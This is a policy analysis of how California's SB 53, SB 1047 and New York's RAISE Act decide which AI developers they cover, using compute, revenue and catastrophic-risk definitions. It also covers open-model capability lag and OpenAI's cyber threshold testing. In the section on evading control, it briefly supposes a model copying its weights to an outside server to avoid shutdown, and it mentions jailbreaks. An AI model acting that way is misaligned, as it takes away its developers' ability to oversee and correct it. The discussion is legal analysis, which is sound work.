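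*Beyond Training* (2026) cites four ways, listed by Pistillo and Villalobos, to get frontier capabilities from a model below a training compute threshold. A developer can fine-tune a smaller model, reuse parts of existing models, expand an existing model, or use an unusually large amount of compute when running the model. Epoch raises a related question about distillation, in which a large model writes the training data for a small one: should the small model's total include the compute that went into the large one? If not, a very capable model can have a modest total only because someone else has already done most of the computation.

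### How far behind the open models are

Open models are the best test of how quickly dangerous capabilities spread beyond the largest companies. Several open-model developers also publish enough information for outsiders to estimate training compute.

In October 2025 Epoch AI found that the best open models trailed the best closed ones by an average of three months on its index. In May 2026 it put the lag at four months, or 8 points. These averages may be too low. *How far behind are open models* compares public benchmarks with private ones and suggests that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also says that private tests may overstate the gap, because the people who run them often rely on outside hosting companies, which may serve the open models in degraded form.

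Hacking ability has been measured directly. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first analysis of how far open models trail closed ones in cyber capability. The strongest open model at the time of testing was GLM-5.2, released in June by the Chinese company Z.ai. On narrow cyber tasks it performed about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. On longer exercises, in which a model must work through a simulated network, it was closer to Opus 4.5, released the previous November. The lag was therefore four to seven months, down from six to ten in AISI's earlier internal tests. A second Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, also matched older closed systems, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

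The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reached a compatible result. It judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the highest cyber capabilities of any open model at its release, but was still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, six to seven months behind on a cyber version of the index. Another Epoch study found that GLM-5.3 could turn published fixes for a web browser into working attacks before users had received the update.

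The companies with the most computing power have stayed ahead, and the gap is largest where the stakes are high. This is some evidence that compute still matters, but these companies also have more staff, more data and private research, so compute may not be the whole explanation.

How much less compute a company used is also hard to infer from how many months it trails the leaders. A company that trails by four months might have used the same number of operations and finished later, or it might have used a hundredth as many with better methods. Training compute at the frontier has grown about fivefold a year, so followers four months behind on that curve would use about 1.7 times less compute than the leaders. The differences in Epoch's table are far bigger. DeepSeek-V3.2 came out less than five months after Grok 4 and scored one point lower, but used about 120 times less compute.

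Neither GLM-5.2 nor DeepSeek V4-Pro seems to have a published compute estimate, and Epoch's table has no figure for the intermediate versions GLM-5 and GLM-5.1. Their predecessors from December 2025, GLM-4.7 and DeepSeek-V3.2, took about 4.4 × 10^24 and 4.2 × 10^24 operations to train. For GLM-5.2 to cross the 10^26 threshold, Z.ai would have had to increase its training compute about 23-fold in six months. So a model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations probably now has hacking skills that only the leading closed models had half a year earlier, though this is not established.

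So Newsom was probably right that a size threshold misses some models worth worrying about. But he was writing about small, specialised models, and the evidence is about general models trained with less compute. The specialised case is harder to judge. Epoch looked for biology models trained with more than 10^25 operations in 2025 and found no publicly disclosed ones, so the 10^26 threshold would not have covered any known biology model. The number of operations doesn't show whether any of those models was dangerous, though.

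Risk also depends on more than capability. Singer and Phillips-Robins note that DeepSeek's models at the time fell below the threshold, although CAISI had found them far easier to hijack or to prompt into ignoring their safeguards than comparable models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Compute as a first filter

Few defenders of compute thresholds now claim that the thresholds measure danger. Bommasani and colleagues, for example, see compute as an initial filter and advise against relying on it alone. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* argues that compute is an objective quantity and lets a regulator intervene early. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* stresses that the burden is low because only a few companies can carry out frontier training runs, each only once or twice a year.

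The filter argument is a good answer to the complaint that thresholds catch harmless models. If the heavier duties depend on test results, the developer of a large weather model that passes loses little more than the cost of the tests. The argument is much weaker against the complaint that thresholds miss dangerous models, because nobody has to test models below the threshold.

*The Closing Window* (2026) considers a stricter setting, where governments try to restrain advanced AI altogether, and gives two conditions for a training threshold to work there. Dangerous models must need large, monitored clusters, and any model trained below the threshold must remain harmless. Spreading a training run over many small clusters could undermine the first condition. SB 53 would still cover the model, because it counts operations wherever they happen, but the run would be harder to detect. Efficiency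 gains undermine the second condition, and they also affect the state laws directly.

The compute filter is easier to defend if it is meant to catch whichever model reaches a dangerous capability first. Leading models usually take a lot of compute to train, so a threshold near the frontier tends to cover them. Others can then learn from their test results what open models may be able to do in four to seven months, which gives software companies, for example, time to fix vulnerabilities. But even a leading model can fall below the threshold, as GPT-5 did by Epoch's estimate.

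Academics increasingly treat compute as one part of a larger system. The computer scientist Sara Hooker makes the best-known case against compute thresholds. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes her view that fixed thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk", because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. *Beyond Training*, from September 2026, accepts thresholds as a useful first screen but argues that they do not govern what happens after training. The most detailed defence of thresholds it surveys, a proposal for measuring and updating the European Union's threshold, also leaves open the problem of computation at the time of use.

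Defenders of compute thresholds generally reply that regulators should update them. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* suggests a regular panel of experts and points to the European Commission, which can revise its threshold without a new act of parliament. But it is unclear whether regulators should raise or lower a threshold. Efficiency gains are a reason to lower it, but the growing number of large training runs is a reason to raise it, because a regulator may not be able to examine every model above it. Epoch's median projection is that more than 200 models will exceed 10^26 operations by the start of 2030.

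Lowering the compute threshold as training becomes more efficient would soon bring many models under the law. Epoch had identified 33 models above 10^25 by mid-2025, and *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028. Yet a threshold of 10^25 would still have excluded Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GLM-4.7. The threshold of 2.8 × 10^24 from the sixfold calculation would have covered all three, but also Meta's Llama 3 70B from 2024, which is less capable than the original GPT-4.

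A regulator can also find dangerous open models by testing them. AISI and CAISI could test GLM-5.2 without knowing its training compute because Z.ai had published the weights, but by then anyone else could download them too.

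## Coverage after the veto: compute combined with company revenue

The experts Newsom appointed after the veto devoted a section of their June 2025 report to whom an AI law should cover. Bommasani and colleagues define a threshold as a rule that puts heavier obligations on whoever exceeds a set value of some quantity, such as training compute. Such rules are common in other fields. For example, American banks with at least $250 billion in assets face closer supervision than smaller ones.

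### Four kinds of threshold

The experts sorted possible thresholds for AI developers into four kinds:

| Based on | Example | The experts' view |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Number of employees | "Generally undesirable" in the AI industry as it stands |
| Cost | Training compute | Not to be used alone |
| The model | Score on a test of finding software flaws | Promising, but it is unclear which tests deserve trust |
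| Impact | Number of commercial users | Promising, but developers may not know the number, especially for open models |

They advised that, by default, a threshold should match the purpose of the law. Legislators can use revenue or staff numbers if they want to spare start-ups, or test results if they want to prevent the misuse of dangerous capabilities. On that advice, a law against AI-assisted weapons or cyberattacks would start from what a model can do.

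Three practical considerations complicate this: how early the quantity can be known, how hard it is to measure, and whether outsiders can check it. A developer can estimate compute before training but has no test results until afterwards and no users until release. The experts noted that earlier AI policy in New York had shown that many companies may decide a rule doesn't apply to them if they alone make that decision.

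The experts thought compute did well on all three counts, and noted that the operators of computing facilities may be able to verify the total. But they also raised the problems already described, including better training methods, distillation and computation at the time of use. They added that models for text, images and other media need very different amounts of compute, and that a count of operations predicts risk poorly because it ignores how people distribute and use a model. They still thought compute might be the best available measure of cost, because monetary cost is hard to compare across developers. This difficulty counts against SB 1047's $100 million test.

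They had more basic objections to a company size test. Small companies can build influential and potentially risky models, as DeepSeek had shown, and even OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI may look small by measures such as staff numbers. A size test could also bring in huge companies from other industries that are only trying out AI. Combining company size with compute doesn't address the first objection, but it does address the second, since a supermarket chain that has never trained a large model would fall below the compute threshold.

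### SB 53's two tiers

California's SB 53 uses compute to determine which developers it covers and revenue to determine how much they have to do. The enacted text, archived by AGORA, covers anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. Compute the developer uses for later modifications counts toward the total, so a company that uses 9 × 10^25 operations to pre-train a model and 2 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning is covered, with a total of 1.1 × 10^26.

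SB 53 has no cost test, so it covers the model in the earlier example even at $0.50 per chip-hour. At that price, a run of 10^26 operations costs about $35 million, too little for SB 1047 to have covered the model. Falling prices would have shrunk SB 1047's coverage, but they will widen SB 53's because more companies will be able to afford a run of that size.

The duties that apply to every frontier developer are fairly light. When a developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a short report covering matters such as the model's intended uses, languages and restrictions. It must also report critical safety incidents, and it may not mislead the public about catastrophic risk or punish safety staff who warn of a serious danger. It doesn't have to test the model for catastrophic risk.

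A large frontier developer, with more than $500 million in revenue, also has the framework and risk-assessment duties described earlier. It must send the state a summary of the risks from internal use of its models, every three months by default, and give its safety staff a way to report concerns anonymously within the company.

Enforcement of SB 53 is weak in the lower tier because the act's civil penalties apply only to large frontier developers. A smaller developer that published nothing and reported no incidents would not face a fine under the act, but its employees could still sue if it retaliated against them for reporting a danger.

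The revenue test counts a developer's gross revenue from all sources in the previous calendar year, plus that of its affiliates, meaning companies under common control. A developer therefore can't avoid the threshold by moving its AI work into a small subsidiary. But a start-up's total doesn't include the revenue of a large company that owns a minority stake without controlling it. Because the test uses the previous year's revenue, a company that earns $50 million in 2026 and $3 billion in 2027 stays in the lower tier until the start of 2028, however powerful the models it releases in the meantime.

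Neither test depends on deployment context, though Newsom's stated objection to SB 1047 was that it ignored this context. SB 53 covers a frontier model whether people use it to diagnose cancer or to write poems. Developers have to list a model's intended uses, but those uses don't affect coverage. Newsom had also warned about small, specialised models, and SB 53 leaves out specialised models of every size, which puts it even further from his veto message on this point than SB 1047 was. If a company spent $200 million training a model that could only design viruses, and used more than 10^26 operations, SB 1047 would have covered the model but SB 53 would not.

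Newsom still signed SB 53, probably because he cared more about what the law required than about which companies it covered, and its requirements are far lighter than SB 1047's. His own experts may also have persuaded him that compute was acceptable as a filter.

### From no revenue test to $500 million

In early July 2025, SB 53 had no revenue test and applied in full to anyone who had trained a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 16 July, proposed adding a threshold of $100 million in annual revenue "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups". The threshold was $500 million when Newsom signed the bill in September.

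This looks like a simple fivefold relaxation, but the structure changed as well. The committee wanted to put the revenue test into the definition of a "large developer", on which the bill's duties depended, so a company below $100 million would have had none of those duties. The enacted law has the lower tier. For a company that has trained a frontier model, the effect depends on its revenue:

| Annual revenue | Committee's proposal | Enacted law |
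|---|---|---|
| $50 million | No duties | Light duties |
| $300 million | Full duties | Light duties |
| $1 billion | Full duties | Full duties |

The legislature said in its findings that it wanted to track the most advanced systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". It gave no reason for choosing $500 million. It also conflated being small with being behind the frontier, though a small company can be at the frontier.

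### The RAISE Act as passed and as amended

New York's legislators first chose a more complicated set of tests. The version of the RAISE Act they passed in June 2025, published by the New York State Senate, covered two kinds of frontier model. The first was a model trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million, calculated from average cloud prices as in SB 1047. The second was a model distilled from one of the first kind at a compute cost above $5 million. The act's duties fell only on a "large developer", meaning one that had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on compute for frontier models.

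The total-spending test made a difference only for distilled models, because a model trained from scratch that met the first definition had already cost more than $100 million. Suppose a start-up spent $6 million distilling a leading company's model and had trained no other frontier model. It would have made a frontier model but would not have been a large developer, so it would have had no duties. If the leading company had spent the same amount distilling its own model, the act would have applied. The clause on distilled models therefore mostly covered the cheaper versions that big companies make of their own products.

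It was still much lower than any other threshold in these laws. At the prices in the earlier example, $5 million buys about 3.6 × 10^24 operations, roughly a twenty-eighth of 10^26 and a little less than Epoch AI's estimate for DeepSeek-V3.2. But the clause applied only to distillation from a model that met the main test, so a company that distilled an already distilled model could have escaped it.

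The position of the $5 million figure changed during drafting. In an earlier text from the New York State Senate, it was part of the definition of a large developer, which required at least one of the developer's frontier models to have a compute cost of at least that amount.

Opponents saw the act as a threat to small companies. The AI Alliance, which had also opposed SB 1047's early drafts, warned in its *raise act campaign* of a "chilling effect" on open-source AI, including the start-ups and researchers who build on open models. Few start-ups would have had duties under the act, since they rarely spend $100 million on frontier training. A better argument is that the act could have hurt them indirectly. If the makers of large open models had kept them out of New York to avoid the law, companies there that build on those models would have lost them.

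Governor Kathy Hochul had until the end of 2025 to act on the RAISE Act. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that she threatened to replace the bill's entire text with California's law or veto it. Assemblymember Alex Bores, the bill's sponsor, negotiated a compromise. A New York governor can sign a bill on the understanding that the legislature will later pass agreed changes, known as chapter amendments. Hochul signed the RAISE Act on those terms in December 2025, and the amendment followed in March 2026.

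Hochul gave her reasons in a memorandum when she signed the original bill, writing that it would impose "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). This criticism is hard to apply to the coverage tests, because figures of $5 million and $100 million are no vaguer than $500 million. It fits the ban on releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" much better, and the amendment removed that ban too. A separate advantage of copying California's tests is that a company can work out once whether both laws apply.

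The amended act, also published by the New York State Senate, repeats SB 53's definitions almost word for word. It drops the training-cost test, the total-spending test, the clause on distilled models, and a rule that made the buyer of a frontier model responsible for it if the seller gave up all rights to the model. Like California's law, it defines a frontier developer as someone who has trained or begun to train a frontier model, so a company that buys a finished model outright may have no duties as a developer.

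Some New York provisions have no equivalent in SB 53. The act applies only to models that someone develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York. MultiState thinks this limit could help the act survive a claim that it interferes with interstate commerce. The act also requires large frontier developers to file a disclosure statement with a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which must publish a list of those that have filed. Developers that don't file face a penalty of $1,000 a day. The public will be able to see from the list which companies accept that the law applies to them, but not which other companies should have filed.

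Several summaries of the act mix its two versions. One in the National Law Review includes the amended law's $500 million revenue test but keeps the $100 million compute cost and the distilled models, neither of which is in the amended definition of a frontier model. It also says the law applies to developers with revenue above $500 million, which leaves out the lighter duties of smaller developers.

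Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* is right that the amendment replaced a test of compute spending with one of revenue, and that fewer developers now face the heavier duties, though that may change if compute prices fall. At $1 per chip-hour, 10^26 operations would cost $69 million. A high-revenue developer that trained a model at that price would have had no duties under the original act, but would have full duties under the amended one.

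### Five cases

The table shows how the four texts differ in particular cases. It assumes the earlier price of $139 million for 10^26 operations and, unless otherwise noted, a general-purpose model.

| Case | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE as passed | RAISE as amended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up with $2 billion from investors and $20 million in revenue trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations | Full duties | Light duties | Full duties | Light duties |
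| Giant company trains a model with 9.5 × 10^25 operations | None | None | None | None |
| Company spends $6 million distilling a frontier model | None | Probably none | Full duties if it has spent over $100 million on frontier models; otherwise none | Probably none |
| Small firm spends $50,000 fine-tuning an open model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations | None for the firm | Probably none for the firm | None for the firm | Probably none for the firm |
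| Private university trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations for research | Full duties | Light or full, depending on revenue | Exempt | Exempt if in New York State |

The start-up's training run costs about $278 million. SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act would have applied the same rules to it as to any other company that could afford such a run. Under the enacted laws, it can release the model, or publish the weights for anyone to download, without writing a safety framework or telling the public about any tests for catastrophic risk. A company that can spend $278 million on computing could presumably afford to write a framework.

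None of the four laws covers the giant company's model, even though it costs $132 million and the company may earn more in a day than the start-up does in a year. SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act would cover the model if the company later applied another 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning.

The enacted laws don't make clear whether a distilled model's compute total includes the operations used to train the larger model. The total covers later modifications to "a preceding foundation model", which clearly describes fine-tuning. Distillation normally trains a separate model, so the larger model's operations probably don't count. If a regulator or a court decided that they do, almost any model distilled from a frontier model would itself be a frontier model.

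In the fine-tuning case, the modified model is a frontier model under SB 53 because the computing total includes the original training. But a frontier developer is a person who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to cross the threshold, and the small firm has used almost none. The most natural reading is that the firm has no duties. The original developer's duties are less clear. It must report critical safety incidents that involve "its frontier models", but SB 53 does not specify whether these include a copy that someone else has altered.

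A revenue test works poorly for organisations that are not businesses, such as universities. SB 53 has no academic exemption, and a large private university can take in more than $500 million a year from tuition, grants and hospitals. If that income counts as gross revenue, such a university would have the same duties as OpenAI, while the start-up with $2 billion in the bank would not. The original RAISE Act exempted academic research at any accredited college or university, but the amended version exempts only institutions in New York State and Empire AI, a research consortium there.

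### Regulating companies or models

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued in 2025 that frontier AI law should regulate the companies that build the most powerful models rather than the models. A revenue test is one way to move toward that approach.

Much of what can go wrong depends on how a company behaves across all its work. For example, its security affects whether thieves can steal model weights, and its treatment of employees affects whether they report dangers. A company may also be developing dozens of models at once, some of which it never releases. Rules that apply separately to each model are poorly suited to these conditions. SB 53's framework is already largely about the company, since it has to cover security, internal governance and internal use.

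Regulating companies also makes some practical problems easier. A company knows last year's revenue before it begins a training run. Listed companies publish their revenue, so outsiders can check it, whereas the leading developers no longer disclose training compute. If better methods let a company build a dangerous model with less compute, a law that applied to everything the company built would still cover that model.

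SB 53 doesn't provide this last benefit, because a large frontier developer's framework has to cover only its frontier models, and its release reports and incident reports concern frontier models too. Epoch estimates that GPT-4.5 took more than 10^26 operations to train and that GPT-5 took fewer than that. If the estimates are right, SB 53's definitions would make OpenAI a large frontier developer because of GPT-4.5, but would leave GPT-5, which is newer and more capable, outside the framework requirement. The legislature could close that gap by extending the framework to all of a large developer's most capable models, however much compute each one took.

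The main objection to a revenue test is that a company's revenue doesn't measure how dangerous its models are. The objection is strongest for open models. A developer that gives away a model's weights may earn little from them, and it can't take them back if somebody finds a way to misuse them. A revenue test therefore puts the lightest requirements on some of the models that most need precautions before release.

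Supporters of the revenue test can answer that it measures a company's ability to comply. Bommasani and colleagues wanted proportionate regulation, with burdens that match the risk and that organisations have the resources to bear. A ten-person company might struggle to run a full programme of risk assessments. This is a good reason for a resource test, but revenue is a poor measure of resources in an industry where start-ups are funded by investors. Annual spending on AI research or computing would identify the start-up in the table at once. These figures are harder for outsiders to check than a listed company's revenue, but the start-up's revenue is also private.

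California's legislators knew about the gaps in SB 53's two tests. In finding (n), they warned about smaller companies, which the revenue test treats lightly, and about models behind the frontier, which the compute test misses if they were made with too few operations. The finding has no legal effect of its own. By July 2026, the progress of open Chinese models had made the danger from models behind the frontier less hypothetical than when Newsom signed the bill.

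### Changing the figures

SB 1047 would have let a state agency change the compute thresholds by regulation. The July 2025 version of SB 53 went further and would have required the Attorney General to redefine "large developer" every year from 2027. The Assembly committee noted that the new definition could use model capabilities or financial resources as well as compute. The Attorney General could not have extended the definition to developers who were poorly resourced or well behind the frontier. If such developers came to pose a substantial catastrophic risk, the Attorney General would have had to report promptly to the legislature with a plan for addressing it.

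Under the enacted law, only the legislature can change the figures. In its yearly review, first due by 1 January 2027, the Department of Technology can only recommend changes. The practical standards it must consider, described earlier, are essentially the three considerations from the experts' report.

The department's instructions also direct it away from the problem in finding (n). Under them, the department should keep the definition of a frontier model aimed at models "at the frontier" and the definition of a large frontier developer aimed at "well-resourced" ones. As the biggest training runs grow, the first instruction could justify raising the threshold above 10^26, even though models at the old threshold would be as dangerous as before. The second gives the department a good reason to look beyond revenue, since a start-up with billions from investors is plainly well resourced.

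Reason Foundation likes the law's narrow scope but expects the compute figure to need repeated updates and questions whether the department can keep up. The department's first report does not appear to have come out by the start of December 2026, a month before the deadline. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and others, still treats which companies to cover as one of the choices that will shape California's approach for years. Ball was one of the report's advisers.

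New York's new office can make rules to implement the RAISE Act and may add reporting requirements, but the act doesn't expressly allow it to change the definitions. The office must suggest any updates to the law in an annual report, and the first report is not due until January 2028.

Newsom has published a separate set of proposals, which four outside experts helped draw up. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) dates their release to 18 November and describes plans for compulsory independent testing, state safety standards and a power to order a model's emergency shutdown. These would mostly change what developers have to do. But one proposal is for baseline standards that "all AI companies must follow". If the legislature took this literally, those standards would apply without any thresholds.

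Another proposal would make developers disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. A threshold based on training compute doesn't capture that use. Legislators could introduce bills from 7 December, and Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra, will make most of the decisions.

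### Whether federal law has displaced the state tests

Congress could override these state laws. SB 53 expressly does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. It also requires the Department of Technology to align its recommended definitions with any in federal law or regulations, as far as the act's purposes allow.

The Trump administration tried to discourage state AI laws with an executive order in December 2025. It told the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" laws and refer them to a new litigation task force, and it threatened to withhold broadband money from states that had them. By May 2026 the department's evaluation had stalled, according to the National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*. An executive order can't repeal a state statute, so the order didn't change the thresholds in California, New York and Illinois.

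The more serious challenge came from a bipartisan draft bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released on 4 June 2026. For three years, it would have stopped states from regulating how companies build AI models. But according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), it would also have adopted much of California's approach at the federal level, with frameworks for developers that had trained the most powerful models and earned more than $500 million in annual revenue. The revenue test could therefore last longer than the state laws that introduced it.

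The sponsors later split the draft into separate bills. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that one of them, the FRONTIER Act, contains the safety rules and would set obligations according to what a system can do. Trahan's office said the act would turn the three states' frontier safety laws into federal ones. In mid-September the bill was still waiting for a committee hearing, and Obernolte hoped for one in November.

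Democrats then won both houses of Congress in the midterm elections. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) wrote in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, on 1 December, that the form of federal AI policy was still unclear and that states might move faster. No federal statute appears to have displaced the state coverage tests by that date. California's tests remain in force, and New York's and Illinois's are due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

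## Catastrophic risk and capability thresholds set by developers

SB 53 uses compute and revenue to determine which developers it covers, but most of a large developer's duties under it concern "catastrophic risk". The term replaced SB 1047's "critical harm" and is narrower in most respects. SB 53 also leaves more to each large developer, which decides how capable a model must be before it could pose such a risk and what precautions should follow.

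### What counts as a catastrophic risk

The enacted text, archived as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on a frontier model will materially contribute to a disaster of a certain size and kind. The disaster must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in damage to property. It must also come from a single incident in which a frontier model does at least one of these things:

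- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- acts with no meaningful human oversight and carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it
- evades the control of its developer or user

SB 53 defines catastrophic risk by both the scale of the harm and how the model contributes to it. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists the deaths and damage as one item alongside the weapons, the crimes and the loss of control, as if any one of the four were enough. Under the statute, a model that might escape its developer's control poses a catastrophic risk only if harm on that scale is a foreseeable and material result.

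The weapons clause is wider than SB 1047's in one way, because enough property damage can meet it without any casualties. A radioactive device that contaminated $2 billion worth of port buildings without hurting anyone would now count. The lost trade probably would not, since the damage must be to property. Property can be intangible, so destroyed data counts, but a fall in a company's share price does not. The term "expert-level" narrows the clause. It would cover a model that explained failed experiments as well as a specialist could, but not one that recited an undergraduate course.

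SB 1047 counted only cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, while SB 53 counts an attack on any target, but only if no human meaningfully oversees it. That condition excludes the rather ordinary case of people using a model under close supervision. Suppose a criminal gang uses a model to write its code, checks every step and shuts down a regional power grid, doing $3 billion in damage. SB 1047 would have counted this attack if the model gave precise instructions. SB 53 doesn't seem to count it, because people directed the attack and the model never escaped their control. If the gang had only named a target and left the model to work alone for a week, the attack probably would count. The legislature's findings list "artificial intelligence-enabled hacking" among the dangers without limiting it to unsupervised attacks, so the gap may be an accident.

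SB 53 replaces SB 1047's open class of offences with a short list of named crimes. The list is easier to apply, but it omits arson, kidnapping and manslaughter. If a model running a chemical plant killed 60 people through a grossly careless error, SB 1047 might have treated that as a critical harm, because its class included crimes of gross negligence. SB 53 probably would not, since murder usually requires something closer to intent. The difficulty of deciding what a model "intended" therefore remains for most of the listed crimes. The only exception is cyberattacks, which count whether or not a human would have committed a crime by doing the same thing.

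The clause on evading control has no equivalent in SB 1047, and SB 53 doesn't define "evading" or "control". The clearest case is a model that copies its weights to an outside server so that nobody can shut it down. Jailbreaks, in which a user gets a model to break its developer's rules, are harder to classify. The model has left the developer's control in a sense, but only by obeying the user, and "evading" suggests that the model itself must escape. Open models are also hard to classify, because a developer that has published the weights has little control left to evade. For those models, the clause would mostly depend on whether the model evades its user.

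The single-incident rule excludes harm that builds up over several incidents. If a model carried out 200 separate thefts of $10 million each, the total loss would be $2 billion, but no single theft would come near the threshold. SB 1047, by contrast, expressly counted a "series of cyberattacks".

Much like SB 1047, SB 53 excludes harm from public information and harm caused by a larger piece of software when the model did not materially contribute to that harm. It adds an exclusion for lawful activity of the federal government. New York and Illinois have the same exclusions, as Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* notes. Because of the federal exclusion, a lawful cyberattack by the US military is outside all three laws, however destructive it is.

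SB 53 defines catastrophic risk more broadly for whistleblowers, to include risks from any foundation model, not just frontier models. A safety employee at a frontier developer therefore has the same protection when warning about one of its smaller models, even though the company has no duty to assess that model.

### The three definitions compared

New York's legislators wrote a third definition into the RAISE Act, which they passed in June 2025. They kept the term "critical harm" but set a higher casualty threshold than California later did.

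| | SB 1047 | RAISE Act as passed | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths and injuries | "Mass casualties", not defined | 100 or more people | More than 50 people |
| Damage | At least $500 million, but no figure for weapons | At least $1 billion | More than $1 billion |
| Must be a single incident | No | No | Yes |
| Weapons | Creation or use | Creation or use | Expert-level help with creation or release |
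| Cyberattacks | On critical infrastructure, by a model or with its precise instructions | Only if an autonomous crime | On any target, without meaningful human oversight |
| Other autonomous conduct | Any Penal Code crime of intent, recklessness or gross negligence | The same, under New York's penal law | Murder, assault, extortion or theft |
| Evading control | Not listed | Not listed | Listed |
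| Other harms of similar gravity | Included | Not included | Not included |

Under the RAISE Act as passed, harm done by a person with a model's help counted only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor in it, the person's conduct was reasonably foreseeable as a "probable consequence" of those activities, and the developer could reasonably have prevented it. The Future of Privacy Forum describes this as narrower than the standard in California's SB 53, which requires only a foreseeable and material risk. "Probable" is a demanding test, because a company with 100 million users might well foresee that one of them will try to build a weapon and still argue that this is not the probable consequence of releasing a chatbot.

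The 2026 amendment replaced New York's definition with California's, which Illinois also copied. All three states' definitions therefore leave out cyberattacks that people direct.

### From a ban on release to a published framework

The bigger change is in what developers must do about the danger. SB 1047 would have forbidden them to release a model if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained after safeguards, and a court could have disagreed with a developer about what was unreasonable. New York's RAISE Act contained a similar ban, but a 2026 amendment replaced it with a requirement to have a framework, so no ban will apply when the state's rules take effect on 1 January 2027. None of the three enacted laws lets a state block a model because it is too dangerous.

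SB 53 instead requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a frontier AI framework. The developer defines thresholds, which are levels of capability at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk. It assesses its frontier models against those thresholds and applies safeguards based on the results. Before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company, it reviews whether the safeguards are good enough. The framework must also cover, among other things, the security of unreleased weights and the chance that a model will get around the company's own oversight. When it releases a new model, the developer must publish a summary of the assessments, their results and the role outsiders played in them.

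The act lists the topics a framework must cover but lets each developer decide what to say about them. For example, a framework must describe how the company approaches outside assessment, and a statement that it seldom uses any would seem to satisfy the text. One developer could set its biological risk threshold at a model that helps a graduate student follow a published protocol, while another could set it at a model that designs a new pathogen unaided.

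Once a developer has published its framework, however, it must follow it. If the developer commits in that framework not to sell any model above a certain level without particular safeguards, releasing one without them breaks the law. California has in effect made developers' commitments enforceable without deciding what they should be. A developer can't violate a commitment it never made, which gives companies a legal reason to keep their frameworks vague.

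SB 53's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, or 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just over the revenue threshold, and only the Attorney General can seek it. SB 1047's maximum for a first violation would have been about $14 million in the earlier example of a $139 million training run, but only after harm or an imminent threat, which SB 53 doesn't require. SB 53 doesn't define a single violation, so releasing a model without four promised safeguards might count as one violation or four. It also doesn't expressly let the Attorney General ask a court to stop a release, which SB 1047 would have allowed.

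### Measuring ability directly

The main advantage of developers' thresholds is that they are based on the dangerous abilities the law is meant to address, such as hacking. Training compute is a poor guide to hacking ability when comparing models from different companies, and revenue is no guide at all. A company can test a model's hacking ability and base its precautions on the result.

In February 2026, OpenAI assessed GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, under its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, which has two danger levels, High and Critical. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) explains that a model is High in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, either by automating a whole operation against a reasonably well-defended target or by automating the discovery and use of software flaws that matter in practice. OpenAI reviewed past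 cyberattacks that had done severe harm and concluded that each had needed advanced exploits, automation of the attack from start to finish, and consistency. It used one test for each skill: professional hacking puzzles, a set of real flaws in web applications, and a simulated network.

GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass OpenAI's thresholds on all three tests. OpenAI did not regard this as proof that the model had reached the High capability level, because the puzzles follow scripted paths and the simulated network has no defenders. It treated the model as High anyway because it could not rule that out. A state regulator that had to prove danger before acting might have hesitated on the same evidence.

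OpenAI also changed its tests, adding scenarios to its simulated network in August 2025, in November 2025 and again for this release, as earlier ones became less informative. No legislature could have revised a statutory test three times in six months. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify*, with Scott Singer as lead writer, makes a related argument for SB 53 as a whole. It argues that AI changes so fast that early rules may lock in the wrong policy while late ones leave people exposed, so the state should let companies, which have most of the expertise, design their own precautions and disclose the evidence for them.

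Direct measurement has a cost, which is noise near the threshold. OpenAI's previous coding model, GPT-5.2-Codex, had not reached High because it was not consistent enough. On the web-application test, which measures consistency, it scored 87% and the new model scored 90%. OpenAI ran 34 challenges three times each, or 102 attempts, so if both models faced the same set the difference is about three successes:

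- 0.87 × 102 ≈ 89
- 0.90 × 102 ≈ 92

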